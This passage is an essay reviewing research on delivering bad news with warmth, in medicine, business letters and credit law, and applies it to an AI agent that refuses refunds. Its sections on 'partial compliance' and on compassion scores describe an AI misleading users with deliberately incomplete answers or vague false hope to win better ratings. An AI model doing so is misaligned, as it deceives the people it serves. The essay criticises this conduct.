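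van Osch, Sep and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing patients' anxiety and uncertainty, and improving recall in bad news consultations*, reported similar results from questionnaires. Reassurance lowered anxiety and uncertainty and improved recall, most clearly for the prognosis. This should probably not count as a second, independent success. The two papers share an author, a design and a sample of 50 healthy women, and they may describe the same women. Van Osch and colleagues also found that the drop in anxiety did not account for the better memory, which leaves the reason for it open.

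In Italy, Danzi and colleagues (2018) showed a similar pair of videos to 60 healthy women and measured their heart rhythms. Viewers of the reassuring version thought the doctor was more empathic and supportive, but they remembered no more than the other viewers, and the heart measurements did not clearly show that they were calmer. Van der Velden and colleagues reviewed the two trials and judged the evidence on recall inconclusive.

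The trials' results may be compatible. With about 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of a few sentences. With 30 in each group, the detectable difference is still a little over 0.7. The Italian trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the Dutch one could have overestimated a small one. Neither found that reassurance made memory worse, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that warmth hides substance, but trials of this size could also miss a moderate harm. They also tested memory for facts that the doctor had stated plainly, and a satisfied listener can remember the words of a prognosis but misunderstand what it means.

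The researchers also added more than warmth. A doctor who says "we will go on looking after you, whatever happens" is being kind but is also making a promise, and a frightened patient may relax because of the promise rather than the tone. The segments in Fogarty and colleagues' experiment concentrated more on the patient's feelings, so it is better evidence about warmth alone. It found less anxiety and reported no gain in memory.

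Clear organisation may help people remember an answer as much as sympathy does. Labrie and colleagues cite an experiment in which students remembered more of a doctor's instructions for patients leaving an emergency department when the doctor announced and numbered the topics. They also list "unfortunately" among the words that help a listener follow, because it signals what kind of information is coming. The "I'm sorry" that opens the warm refund message could help customers for the same reason, even if they doubt that a machine can be sorry.

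### A compassionate video by email

*Preconsultation compassion video to reduce anxiety among patients* (Winn, Grana and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea outside the laboratory. A cancer centre in the United States emailed new patients one of two introductory videos before their first appointment. Both featured the centre's medical director, and one contained five extra compassionate statements based partly on those that Fogarty and colleagues had used. The researchers randomised 2,043 patients, and 362 of them completed an anxiety questionnaire on arrival. The median score was 7 out of 21 in both groups.

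Only a quarter of the patients who took part said they had watched their video. Among those who had, anxiety did not differ between the two versions, and the director's median compassion rating was 20 out of 20 for both. Because the extra statements did not make the director seem warmer, the trial does not refute the earlier experiments. The video offered every patient the same sympathy, typically nine days before the appointment, and could not respond to anything the patient said. Stock phrases in an automated message have the same limitations, so this failure to convey more warmth may be informative about AI.

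### How doctors turn down requests

A doctor who refuses to prescribe a drug is more like an AI that declines a request. Paterniti, Fancher and colleagues (2010), in *Getting to "no"*, studied recordings of visits in which actors posing as patients asked primary care doctors in California and New York for an antidepressant. The doctors did not prescribe the drug in 88 of 199 visits, and the researchers analysed 84 of these.

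In 53 of those visits, the doctors worked from the patient's point of view. They asked about the reasons for the request, suggested a different diagnosis, or referred the patient to a mental health professional. In another 26, they took a more narrowly medical approach, prescribing a sleep aid or ordering tests. They simply said no in only five. The actors reported significantly higher satisfaction when the doctor had worked from their point of view.

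Time repeated the researchers' advice that doctors should not refuse by outright rejection, but five visits are little evidence for that. The comparison with the 26 medical refusals is more interesting because those patients also left with something, such as a prescription for sleep or an order for tests. Patients were apparently less satisfied with a substitute when the doctor had not addressed their own concern. But the doctors chose their own approaches, and those who asked more questions may have been better communicators in general. The approaches also differed in what they offered patients, so this study, like those of AI refusals, cannot isolate the effect of warmth.

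Asking about the request may be the most useful of these approaches for an AI agent. If the customer wants a backdated receipt, an agent that asks why will learn that the headphones have failed and can then bring up the warranty. It has to ask carefully, since a question about motives can sound like an accusation.

*Media, messages, and medication*, a review of how patients come to want particular drugs, describes three things doctors offer in place of the drug: another explanation or treatment, an agreement to reconsider if the patient has not improved by a set date, and a promise to stay in touch. A doctor might write an antibiotic prescription and ask the patient not to fill it if things improve by Wednesday, or promise to call on Thursday morning. Each of these offers changes the substance of the refusal. Agreeing to reconsider makes the refusal conditional, which would be misleading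 in the refund case, where the decision is final.

Satisfied patients do not always get better care. *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs* describes doctors who referred patients to another practitioner. This seemed to save time without upsetting anyone, but the researchers warned that it could lead to needless examinations and treatment elsewhere. An AI agent that sends every disappointed customer to a human colleague could also get good ratings because it avoids upsetting them.

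Psychiatric News (2017) reported a study in which patients were no less satisfied when doctors refused requests for antibiotics or imaging, although refusing some other requests was associated with lower satisfaction. Joseph Ross, an editor at the journal that published the study, thought this was because doctors had received a lot of preparation for refusing those two requests. That is plausible, but patients may also have heard that antibiotics are often unnecessary, or may care less about a scan than about other things they ask for.

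### Bad news makes the speaker seem less caring

Patients may judge a doctor's manner partly by the news they receive. Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of "bad news" and "neutral/good news" on patients' perception*, asked 186 cancer outpatients in Sweden to rate their doctor's empathy after a consultation, on a scale from 10 to 50. The median rating was 44 among the 31 patients who had received bad news, such as a relapse, and 48 among the 155 who had received good or neutral news. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, but it appeared even though the bad-news consultations were longer (a median of 45 minutes against 30).

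Tranberg and colleagues offer several explanations. Patients may blame the doctor for the news, or may think especially well of a doctor who has just relieved their fears. When the news is bad, doctors may also concentrate on the message and pay less attention to the patient. These explanations cannot be separated, because nobody recorded what the doctors said. The two groups of patients also differed. For example, prostate cancer accounted for 39% of those with good or neutral news and 3% of those with bad news, and the group with bad news contained more women and more people whose treatment could not cure them.

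Researchers can test this with an AI agent by keeping its wording the same while changing the decision. If people blame the messenger, they will rate a kind sentence as less warm when it comes with a denial than when it comes with an approval. A developer who compared the two ratings might then conclude that the denials needed more sympathy, when customers actually disliked the decision. To judge the wording, the developer would have to compare warm and cold versions of the same denial.

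### From doctors to AI agents

The analogue patients in these experiments knew that the bad news on screen was not about them. Someone who has really lost money or been refused help may be angrier, and may read a kind phrase as an attempt to manage them. The measured effects also mostly concern the first few minutes. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that very few studies looked at patients' later decisions, the outcome that matters most for the claim that warmth raises uptake.

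Most agents write rather than speak, so they can't use tone of voice, facial expressions or silence. Some evidence suggests that a written reply can still help. Song, Xiu and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroscience on breaking bad news*, had 93 medical students and 15 breast cancer patients, all women, read a patient's worries and various replies from a doctor. Based on the readers' emotions and trust, they recommend that doctors in most situations acknowledge the worry and then give information or advice. Above all, they advise doctors not to dismiss the worry. For the refund agent, this would favour one sentence of acknowledgement followed by the facts over a long passage of sympathy.

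Physical presence may matter less than doctors used to assume. Mueller, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person*, combined studies of cancer diagnoses and genetic test results. People who heard the news by phone were about as anxious as those who heard it in person, and the difference of 0.1 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. Satisfaction varied from study to study. But trained humans still made the calls, and some patients had declined to take part because they wanted to hear the news in person.

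Cancer patients also seem willing to learn from an artificial presenter. ecancer (2026) reported that patients who watched videos with an AI avatar before their first radiotherapy consultation felt less stress than those who watched a standard educational video. The videos prepared patients for a consultation, which is an easier task than telling them that treatment has failed.

A doctor often has months to repair the relationship after a painful conversation. In one study of 265 people with advanced cancer that van der Velden and colleagues review, patients' sense of alliance with their oncologist was no different a few days after a frank discussion of prognosis, but had grown stronger three months later. The shop's customer may never talk to the agent again, so any goodwill that honesty builds over time would go to the shop, if to anyone.

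The promise of continued care accounted for much of the effect in the experiments on reassurance, but it is the hardest thing to transfer to an AI agent. A patient can hold a doctor to that promise at the next appointment, but an agent that tells a customer "I'm here for you" usually hasn't committed to anything and may keep no memory of the conversation. It could make a narrower promise, like a doctor who says they will call on Thursday. The refund agent could offer to check in a week whether the maker has received the warranty claim, provided the shop has equipped it to do so and a member of staff deals with the claim if the check fails.

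## Can kind wording hide the bad news?

In the experiments on reassurance, the doctors stated the facts plainly and the researchers kept them the same. When a company or an AI agent writes a kind refusal, nobody holds the facts fixed, and the kindness may obscure the bad news. The table shows three ways this could happen to the customer whose headphones failed after 47 days.

| What goes wrong | Example message | What the customer may conclude |
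|---|---|---|
| The writer delays or dilutes the news | "Thank you so much for your patience. I'm sorry about your headphones, and we look carefully at every request. As yours came after 47 days, a refund may be difficult." | The shop hasn't decided yet |
| The reader takes sympathy as a sign that the answer may change | "We will not refund your headphones, because our limit is 30 days. I'm so sorry. This product has let you down, and I wish I could give you a different answer." | The agent agrees with me, so I should ask again |
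| The reader feels comforted and stops asking | "We will not refund your headphones, because our limit is 30 days. Please don't worry. You did nothing wrong, and we value you as a customer." | There is nothing more to find out |

A careful editor would catch the diluted message because it contains no decision, but would probably pass the sympathetic one, which gives both the decision and the reason. Its effect depends on what customers infer, so a researcher would have to ask them whether they think the shop might reverse its decision. The comforting message leaves out the warranty. A cold message could leave it out too, but an annoyed customer might ask what else they can do, while a soothed one might leave without asking.

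### Good communicators and false hopes

Patients who think highly of their doctor's communication can be badly wrong about their treatment. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 people in the United States whose lung or colorectal cancer had already spread when doctors found it. Chemotherapy can lengthen these patients' lives, usually by weeks or months, but it does not cure them. A few months after diagnosis, interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not give the correct answer, "not at all likely".

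Patients also rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave enough information, encouraged questions and showed courtesy and respect. Those who gave higher ratings were more often wrong about the cure. In the lung cancer group, 61% of patients who scored their doctors below 80 out of 100 were wrong, compared with 74% of those who gave full marks. In the colorectal group, the figures were 72% and 85%. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity and education, patients who gave full marks had 1.9 times the odds of being wrong compared with those who gave a score below 80.

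This is a correlation, and several explanations fit it. Warm doctors may have explained the prognosis less clearly. Optimistic doctors may have produced both the false hope and the high ratings, which Weeks and colleagues think is the likeliest explanation. Patients who expected a cure may have rated their doctors more highly because of it. Or some patients may be hopeful people who answer every question favourably. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* adds that patients may choose not to believe that their disease is incurable, or may use optimism to cope. Weeks and colleagues could not decide between these explanations because they had no recordings of what the doctors said.

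The rating also covers much more than warmth. Two of its five questions are about explanations and information, and many patients who gave full marks on both had still misunderstood the most important fact. People who miss a piece of news usually don't know they missed it. A developer therefore learns little by asking customers whether a denial was clear, and should instead ask what they were told.

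*Patient Perception of Physician Compassion* (Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of optimism. At a clinic in Houston, 100 patients with advanced cancer each watched two four-minute videos in which an actor played a doctor. One doctor said explicitly that no further treatment was available. The other added vague remarks about possible future treatments, including the chance of more treatment if the patient grew stronger. Both made five empathic statements and used the same body language.

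Patients rated the more optimistic doctor as more compassionate, with a median score of 15 against 23 on a scale from 0 to 50, where lower scores mean more compassion. More patients also rated the optimistic doctor as trustworthy (63, against 39 for the blunter doctor). When asked to choose, 57 preferred the optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the blunter one and 21 had no preference. Patients tended to favour whichever doctor they saw second, but the researchers varied the order, and the difference in compassion scores also appeared in ratings of the first video alone.

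This supports the idea that optimism raised the ratings in the survey by Weeks and colleagues, but it does not show that kind sentences conceal bad news, because the number of kind sentences never changed. It does show that people give vague speakers credit for kindness. If a shop scored its agent on compassion, the agent could raise its score by adding "we may be able to look at this again" to a final decision, and customers might trust it more.

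Honesty may do less harm in a longer relationship. Van der Velden and colleagues review a study of 590 patients with advanced cancer. Patients whose doctors had estimated their life expectancy were less likely to overestimate it by years, and they did not report a worse relationship with the doctor. A patient who has known an oncologist for months has other evidence of the doctor's good intentions, whereas Tanco and colleagues' patients saw two strangers for four minutes each.

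Hopeful talk may do little harm if the speaker also states the bad news. Robinson (2008) found no direct effect of optimistic information in cancer consultations, and suggested that doctors emphasise the hopeful aspects of a prognosis while stating the pessimistic ones clearly.

Even useful advice can draw attention away from bad news. Weeks and colleagues cite research in which doctors and patients moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule. Their shared focus on the next step encouraged false optimism. Pointing a customer to the warranty too soon after an unclear decision could have a similar effect. The customer might read "you can claim with this form" and expect the form to get them a refund.

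### Buffers in refusal letters

Teachers of business writing have argued for decades about how to open a refusal. A textbook from CAUL-CBUA, a group of university libraries in Atlantic Canada, recommends starting with a buffer, which is a neutral or positive opening such as thanks for an application. The justification comes next, and then the bad news. The textbook recommends this order because readers who get bad news tactlessly may be too angry or sad to follow the explanation. It also says that some readers may not notice bad news placed this way.

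Ohio State University's *Up-Front Rejection The Best Policy For Most Refusal Letters* (1999) describes two experiments in which Kitty Locker, a professor of English, tested this kind of advice. In one, 886 students read a letter refusing them credit at a furniture store. In the other, 663 students read a rejection from a graduate school. Some letters opened with a buffer and others with the refusal. Locker concluded that buffers may annoy readers, who "can usually see right through" them, and advised writers to leave them out.

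In the credit experiment, students who were surprised by the rejection reacted worst. They were less likely to say they would shop at the store again and more likely to send a friend elsewhere. This may be another reason to avoid a cheerful opening, which could raise false hope.

Other studies suggest that reasons and alternatives matter more than courtesy. Limaye found in *Buffers in Bad News Messages and Recipient Perceptions* that writers can promote goodwill by offering alternatives or solutions. Janssen and Jansen tested Dutch letters denying insurance claims in *Quantity versus quality* (2013). Readers found letters with arguments more polite and persuasive, especially when the arguments were strong, though a third argument added little. In their earlier experiments, giving reasons was the only politeness strategy that improved readers' opinions, and two others had no effect.

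Some evidence goes against Locker. Jansen and Janssen (2010), in *Explanations First*, argue for putting the explanation before the decision in Dutch letters. Janssen and Jansen also describe an experiment on product recalls in which polite wording made readers more willing to accept the bad news. These studies mostly asked readers what they thought of a letter, so it is unclear how many missed that the answer was no.

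Buffers may help writers more than readers. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes an experiment in which people expected to give or receive both good and bad results from a fake personality test. A slight majority of the givers wanted to start with the good news, generally because starting with the bad made them uncomfortable. More than three-quarters of the receivers wanted the bad news first.

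Organisations can have their own reasons to soften a message. Janssen and Jansen quote a letter in which accountants told a client about a fault in its bookkeeping: "Customer's safekeeping records are not always updated for current charges." *Walking a Fine Line*, a study of an insurance company's letters, criticised such negative messages as working against their readers' interests. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent feels no awkwardness that it needs to relieve, but a model trained on letters like these may soften bad news in the same way.

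The results on surprise favour having the refund agent open with "I'm sorry" rather than "Thank you for telling us", which could introduce any answer. To follow Locker's advice fully, the agent would state the decision in its first sentence and express sympathy afterwards.

### Partial compliance without a refusal

Partial compliance, the kind of refusal that users liked best in the study by Zheng and colleagues, never states the refusal, whereas even a badly organised letter states it somewhere. They define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and say it creates an "illusion of compliance". Participants still rated it as more transparent than a direct refusal, perhaps because they did not notice what was missing or because any longer answer seemed more open than "I can't answer that."

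Every sentence in a reply can be true even when the reply leaves something out. But people normally assume that someone who answers without reservation has given the best answer available. A developer who trains a model to leave things out, and to word the reply so that users won't notice, is using that assumption to create a false belief, which is deception by most ordinary definitions.

One defence of vague answers is that people often give them too. Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that speakers use them to be polite in awkward situations. Often the listener understands and is not deceived. A user who asks for jokes and gets a paragraph about the history of humour can see that it contains no jokes. But a vague answer can mislead readers who cannot tell that something is missing. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous and receives only general advice to be careful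 may conclude that no exact figure exists. The customer who asks for a backdated receipt and gets only general information about receipts may think the date will be changed.

Another defence is that announcing the gap helps people with bad intentions, because they learn what to keep asking about. This has some merit if the AI names the missing detail precisely, but much less if it only says "I've left out some details for safety reasons", since a determined person would learn little from that beyond what the incomplete answer already showed.

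Telling users that the answer leaves something out might make the reply less popular. Redirection, which announces the refusal, got lower ratings than partial compliance. But redirection often only offers information, while partial compliance supplies some, so the difference in ratings does not isolate the effect of the announcement. Researchers could measure that effect by giving people the same partial answer with and without a sentence saying that something is missing. Until they do, an agent should include the sentence, because it lets users know to look elsewhere for the rest.

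### Whose side is the agent on?

Sympathy can also mislead people about whom an agent represents. In *Who Cares?* (2026), Branch and Covaci set up two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one told to be warm and the other told to be neutral and direct. Both received the same message from a user who had an unclear rejection notice and wanted to know what to do next. The warm assistant began its reply with "I'm sorry you're dealing with that" and offered to help the user work through the notice. The neutral assistant asked for the text and promised to extract the reason, evidence, deadline and possible next steps.

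Branch and Covaci argue that sympathy is odd when the chatbot belongs to the institution that rejected the user's application. The sympathy makes the chatbot look like the user's ally, although the chatbot represents the authority that made the decision. They call this an implied promise of advocacy. A customer who believed it might wait for the agent to argue their case with the shop instead of complaining to a manager. The objection would not apply to an independent assistant the customer had chosen, because that assistant could take their side.

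Branch and Covaci's argument rests on their interpretation of examples. They wrote three situations, lightly edited a single model's replies and analysed them without testing how users react. They cite an experiment on a vaccination chatbot in which supportive wording made users feel less autonomous when the chatbot often failed to answer their questions. This fits their view that warmth raises expectations, though the experiment did not concern denials. They also accept that a warm reply may help people persist with a tiresome procedure.

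Their two replies differ in content as well as tone. The neutral one mentions a deadline and covers the possibility that the notice gives no reasons, while the warm one does neither. A single pair could differ by chance, but if instructions to be warm regularly led a model to drop deadlines, readers of the warm replies would miss part of the news however carefully they read. Researchers could check by generating several hundred such pairs and counting what each reply contains.

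### What the law requires a denial to contain

Some denials must include particular facts, whatever their tone. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, such as too little income for the amount requested. Citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Locker advised writers to give a reason when it makes the organisation look good, but a US lender cannot refuse to give its reasons because they make it look bad.

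The duty to give reasons was still in force in late 2026, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had recently changed Regulation B. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes from 21 July, none of which removes the duty. The new rule removes a test under which a policy's effects alone could show discrimination, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes for particular groups. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer-law centre NCLC, criticises the same changes.

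Using an algorithm does not remove this duty either. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* summarises a CFPB circular that held lenders responsible for these notices even when another company supplied the model or made the decision. The circular was guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The organisation must then explain clearly what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits, but it would not cover an ordinary refund for headphones. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms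 their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right appears to have been in force since August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but most of Chapter III, which contains the main duties for high-risk systems, does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX.

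Its practical effect is less certain, because the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk are delayed. Digital Policy Alert (2026) also records a grace period for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system to make decisions about them. For now, a person could have a right to an explanation but not know that an AI decision was made about them.

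Neither law prescribes a tone, so a lender can apologise as warmly as it likes, provided the notice includes the required facts. Developers can also use the requirements to check for dilution by having the agent write the decision and the reasons first, add the sympathy, and then confirm that the reasons are still there. This check cannot prevent the other two problems, since a notice can meet every legal requirement and still leave an applicant thinking that a sympathetic lender will reconsider.

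### Cold wording can hide the news too

Supporters of warmth can reply that people who feel attacked also take in less. A customer who reads "You asked 47 days after buying them" as an accusation may start typing an angry answer before reaching the sentence about the warranty. The textbook's case for buffers rests on a similar idea. The small experiments on reassurance and recall gave mixed evidence for it, and they concerned incurable cancer, which is likely to overwhelm a listener more than a refused refund would.

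If the reply is right, it is a reason to acknowledge the customer's feelings, but not to give a vague decision or a long buffer. It also covers only what people take in. A calm customer could remember every word of "I wish I could give you a different answer" and still think the shop might change its mind. The agent can address this by stating that the decision is final right after expressing sympathy: "I'm sorry, I know you hoped for your money back. The decision is final and asking again won't change it, but the maker will repair your headphones for free."

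## Do people rely too much on a warm AI?

A customer can understand a denial and still be wrong to accept it. If the agent applies the 30-day rule to faulty goods that the shop covers for 90 days, a customer who gives up loses a refund the shop owes them. The experiments on whether warmth makes this more likely used chatbots that answer questions or give advice, and refusals raise further problems.

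### Calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance is the share of right answers a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones scores 100 points. Accepting everything or rejecting everything scores 0, because the person isn't distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) used this measure with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers were all women, with an average of 15 years of experience, and none had used a chatbot based on a large language model. Each looked at four mock-ups of a chatbot conversation and said whether she would follow the advice, which gave 244 decisions. About half of the advice was wrong. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine, and others were contested,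 such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth.

Four bots gave the same advice in different voices. One was neutral, one reported what most local health workers did, one told stories about a fellow worker, and one cited health department guidelines. The table shows how often the workers followed each bot's advice. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Bot | Routine: right advice followed | Routine: wrong advice followed | Calibrated reliance | Contested: right advice followed | Contested: wrong advice followed | Calibrated reliance |
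|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| Peer statistics | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Friend | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2 |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

On routine questions, the health department bot scored 90.5 − 9.1 = 81.4 points. The friend bot scored 75 − 90 = −15, so workers followed its wrong advice more often than its right advice. These rates come from few decisions, since 90% is 18 out of 20 and 9.1% is one out of 11. Workers accepted significantly more wrong advice from the friend bot than from the neutral one, but the two bots' difference in calibrated reliance was not significant (p = .095).

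The friend bot was the warmest of the four, but it also had its own name, picture and source of authority, and the source may explain most of the result. When the health department bot was wrong, it misquoted guidelines that the workers had learned in training, so they could compare its advice with what they remembered. One worker said that the official style made her slow down and notice the mistake. When the friend bot was wrong, it described what a colleague had done, which workers couldn't check against their training. The peer statistics bot had a factual tone, yet workers followed 12 of its 15 pieces of wrong advice on contested questions, so colleagues' apparent approval may mislead people even without a warm tone.

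The refund agent could copy the useful part of the official bot without its official tone. It could name the returns rule and link to it, so that the customer can check the decision however kind the message is.

When workers chose which of two bots they preferred, the friend bot won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department bot won 11. A developer who picked the most popular bot would have picked the one whose mistakes the workers caught least often.

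### A cheerful chatbot that is wrong half the time

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is a cleaner test of tone. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. One question was which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered Asian elephants, but the right answer was bottlenose dolphins. Each participant was randomly assigned a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

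When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm. The coefficient was 0.72, an odds ratio of about 2, so someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people to rely on the chatbot too much without noticing, but their other results make this less certain.

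| Outcome | Effect of the warm chatbot (coefficient) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | .030 |
| Agreement when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | .057 |
| Agreement on all questions | 0.47 | .077 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.18 | .225 |

Warmth had almost the same effect on agreement with right answers as on agreement with wrong ones. One effect was just inside the .05 threshold for significance and the other just outside it, but the difference between them was tiny compared with the uncertainty in each. Warmth may have made people agree more whether the chatbot was right or wrong, without much changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

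People could agree more with wrong answers without becoming clearly less accurate because each question had three wrong options. Someone who would otherwise have picked a different wrong option is no less accurate for agreeing with the chatbot. The estimate still leans towards lower accuracy, so a larger study might find a real drop.

Warmth did not detectably change how people checked answers either. They were about as likely to ask the chatbot a further question, consult another AI or open an ordinary web page whether or not the chatbot was warm. Checking seemed to depend mainly on the person. For all six questions, 82 participants visited ordinary web pages, while 63 never did. People who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

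A general increase in agreement can still do harm, depending on how often the agent is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Suppose warmth makes customers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any denial, and 95 of every 100 denials are correct. For every 100 denials, customers then accept 9.5 more correct ones and 0.5 more mistaken ones. They benefit overall unless wrongly giving up a refund harms them more than 19 times as much as a pointless dispute, which it easily could if the refund is for expensive headphones and the dispute takes five minutes.

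The experiment also lacked a cold chatbot. Participants rated the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so even the neutral one was fairly warm. The added warmth consisted of praise and enthusiasm, which are very different from sympathy such as "I'm sorry, I know you hoped for your money back." Because both chatbots gave the same answers, the experiment also didn't capture any extra mistakes that training a model to be warm might cause.

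### Trusting an AI and acting on its advice

People can say they trust a chatbot more without relying on it more. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a study of 115 people and more than 2,000 conversations, found that a model's warmth affected how much people said they trusted it. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that praise could raise trust by making the model feel more like a social presence. But when a model that praised users also changed its opinions to match theirs, it seemed less authentic and they trusted it less. Neither result shows whether people accepted more wrong answers.

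In one part of *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 31 people played investors and discussed shares with two AI advisers, one extroverted and one conscientious. They then ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's. The correlation was 0.12 after talking to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after the conscientious one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7).

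This is thin evidence against friendly advisers. Both correlations are weak, and with so few people the gap between them could be due to chance. Only the subgroup whose investment preferences both advisers had identified reasonably well felt more comfortable relying on the extroverted one. The two advisers also differed in much more than warmth. The researchers made the extroverted one more agreeable and open, but less conscientious and less anxious. It dwelt on the attractions of an investment and overlooked serious drawbacks, so participants who made poor choices may have lacked information. A refund agent that apologised warmly but didn't mention the warranty would cause the same kind of problem.

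Two larger experiments found no clear effect of warmth on behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget then rejected it, and the assistant's warmth made no detectable difference. When the assistant did not tailor its explanations to the participant's background, warmth made it less persuasive, with confidence in the experts falling about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or that participants recognised them as an attempt to persuade.

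That experiment measured deference to an AI, not overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer. It does show that a plain tone doesn't prevent deference, since more than half of those who had agreed with the experts changed their minds even after talking to the neutral assistant.

The other experiment, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), covered more people and more cultures. In it, 2,400 people in six countries each chatted with one of four versions of a chatbot about everyday subjects such as food. Some versions looked and wrote more like a person, and some showed more empathy and warmth. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real stakes. The most humanlike version received almost exactly as many points as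 the least humanlike one. A further test ruled out any difference in trust larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

This is good evidence against a large general effect of warmth on trust, at least in casual conversation. But entrusting points to a chatbot after talking about food is quite different from believing what it says about a refund. The average could also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, for example, people reported more trust in the more humanlike chatbots, although the samples in each country were too small for firm conclusions.

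Some evidence suggests that warmth can matter in particular situations. *Rel-A.I* (2024), which proposed a way to measure reliance on language models, found that a model's warmth could affect how far people relied on the same expression of certainty. People may therefore rely on "I'm fairly sure" to a different degree when it comes from a friendly agent than when it comes from a curt one. Together, the experiments make a large effect of warmth on reliance unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible when people are unsure, as a customer who has only vaguely heard of the shop's returns policy probably is.

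### What if the mistake is a refusal?

An answer usually gives people something to check, so someone who doubts the claim about elephants can look it up. A refusal may offer only its reason, and a person who accepts it often does nothing further. If a customer is wrongly refused a refund, the mistake then stays hidden because the customer doesn't expect the money to arrive.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why hidden mistakes matter. In one experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions, and about half of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI. The AI was either always right or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure about.

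| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

Students became wary of a bad adviser only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, the difference between the two groups was not significant. Most customers who are wrongly denied are in a similar position, because nobody tells them about the mistake. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but they did not assign flattery at random, so this does not show that a warmer tone would have persuaded more students.

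People rely too much on a refusal most directly when they treat a mistaken one as final. For denials, calibrated reliance would be the share of customers who drop their claim after a correct denial minus the share who drop it after a mistaken one. In a rough parallel, one bot told one of the health workers that if a child missed the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months, nobody should give it later. She had never heard of this rule, but she accepted it because the bot said that a colleague had given the same advice. The bot was wrong and its tone was friendly, but the colleague's supposed approval may have mattered more than the friendliness.

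A customer has a stronger motive to question a denial than the health worker had to question that advice, or a quiz participant has to question a fact about elephants. This could keep customers from relying too much on the AI. But part of that motive is annoyance, which a kind message may reduce. We can't tell from the experiments on answers which effect would be larger.

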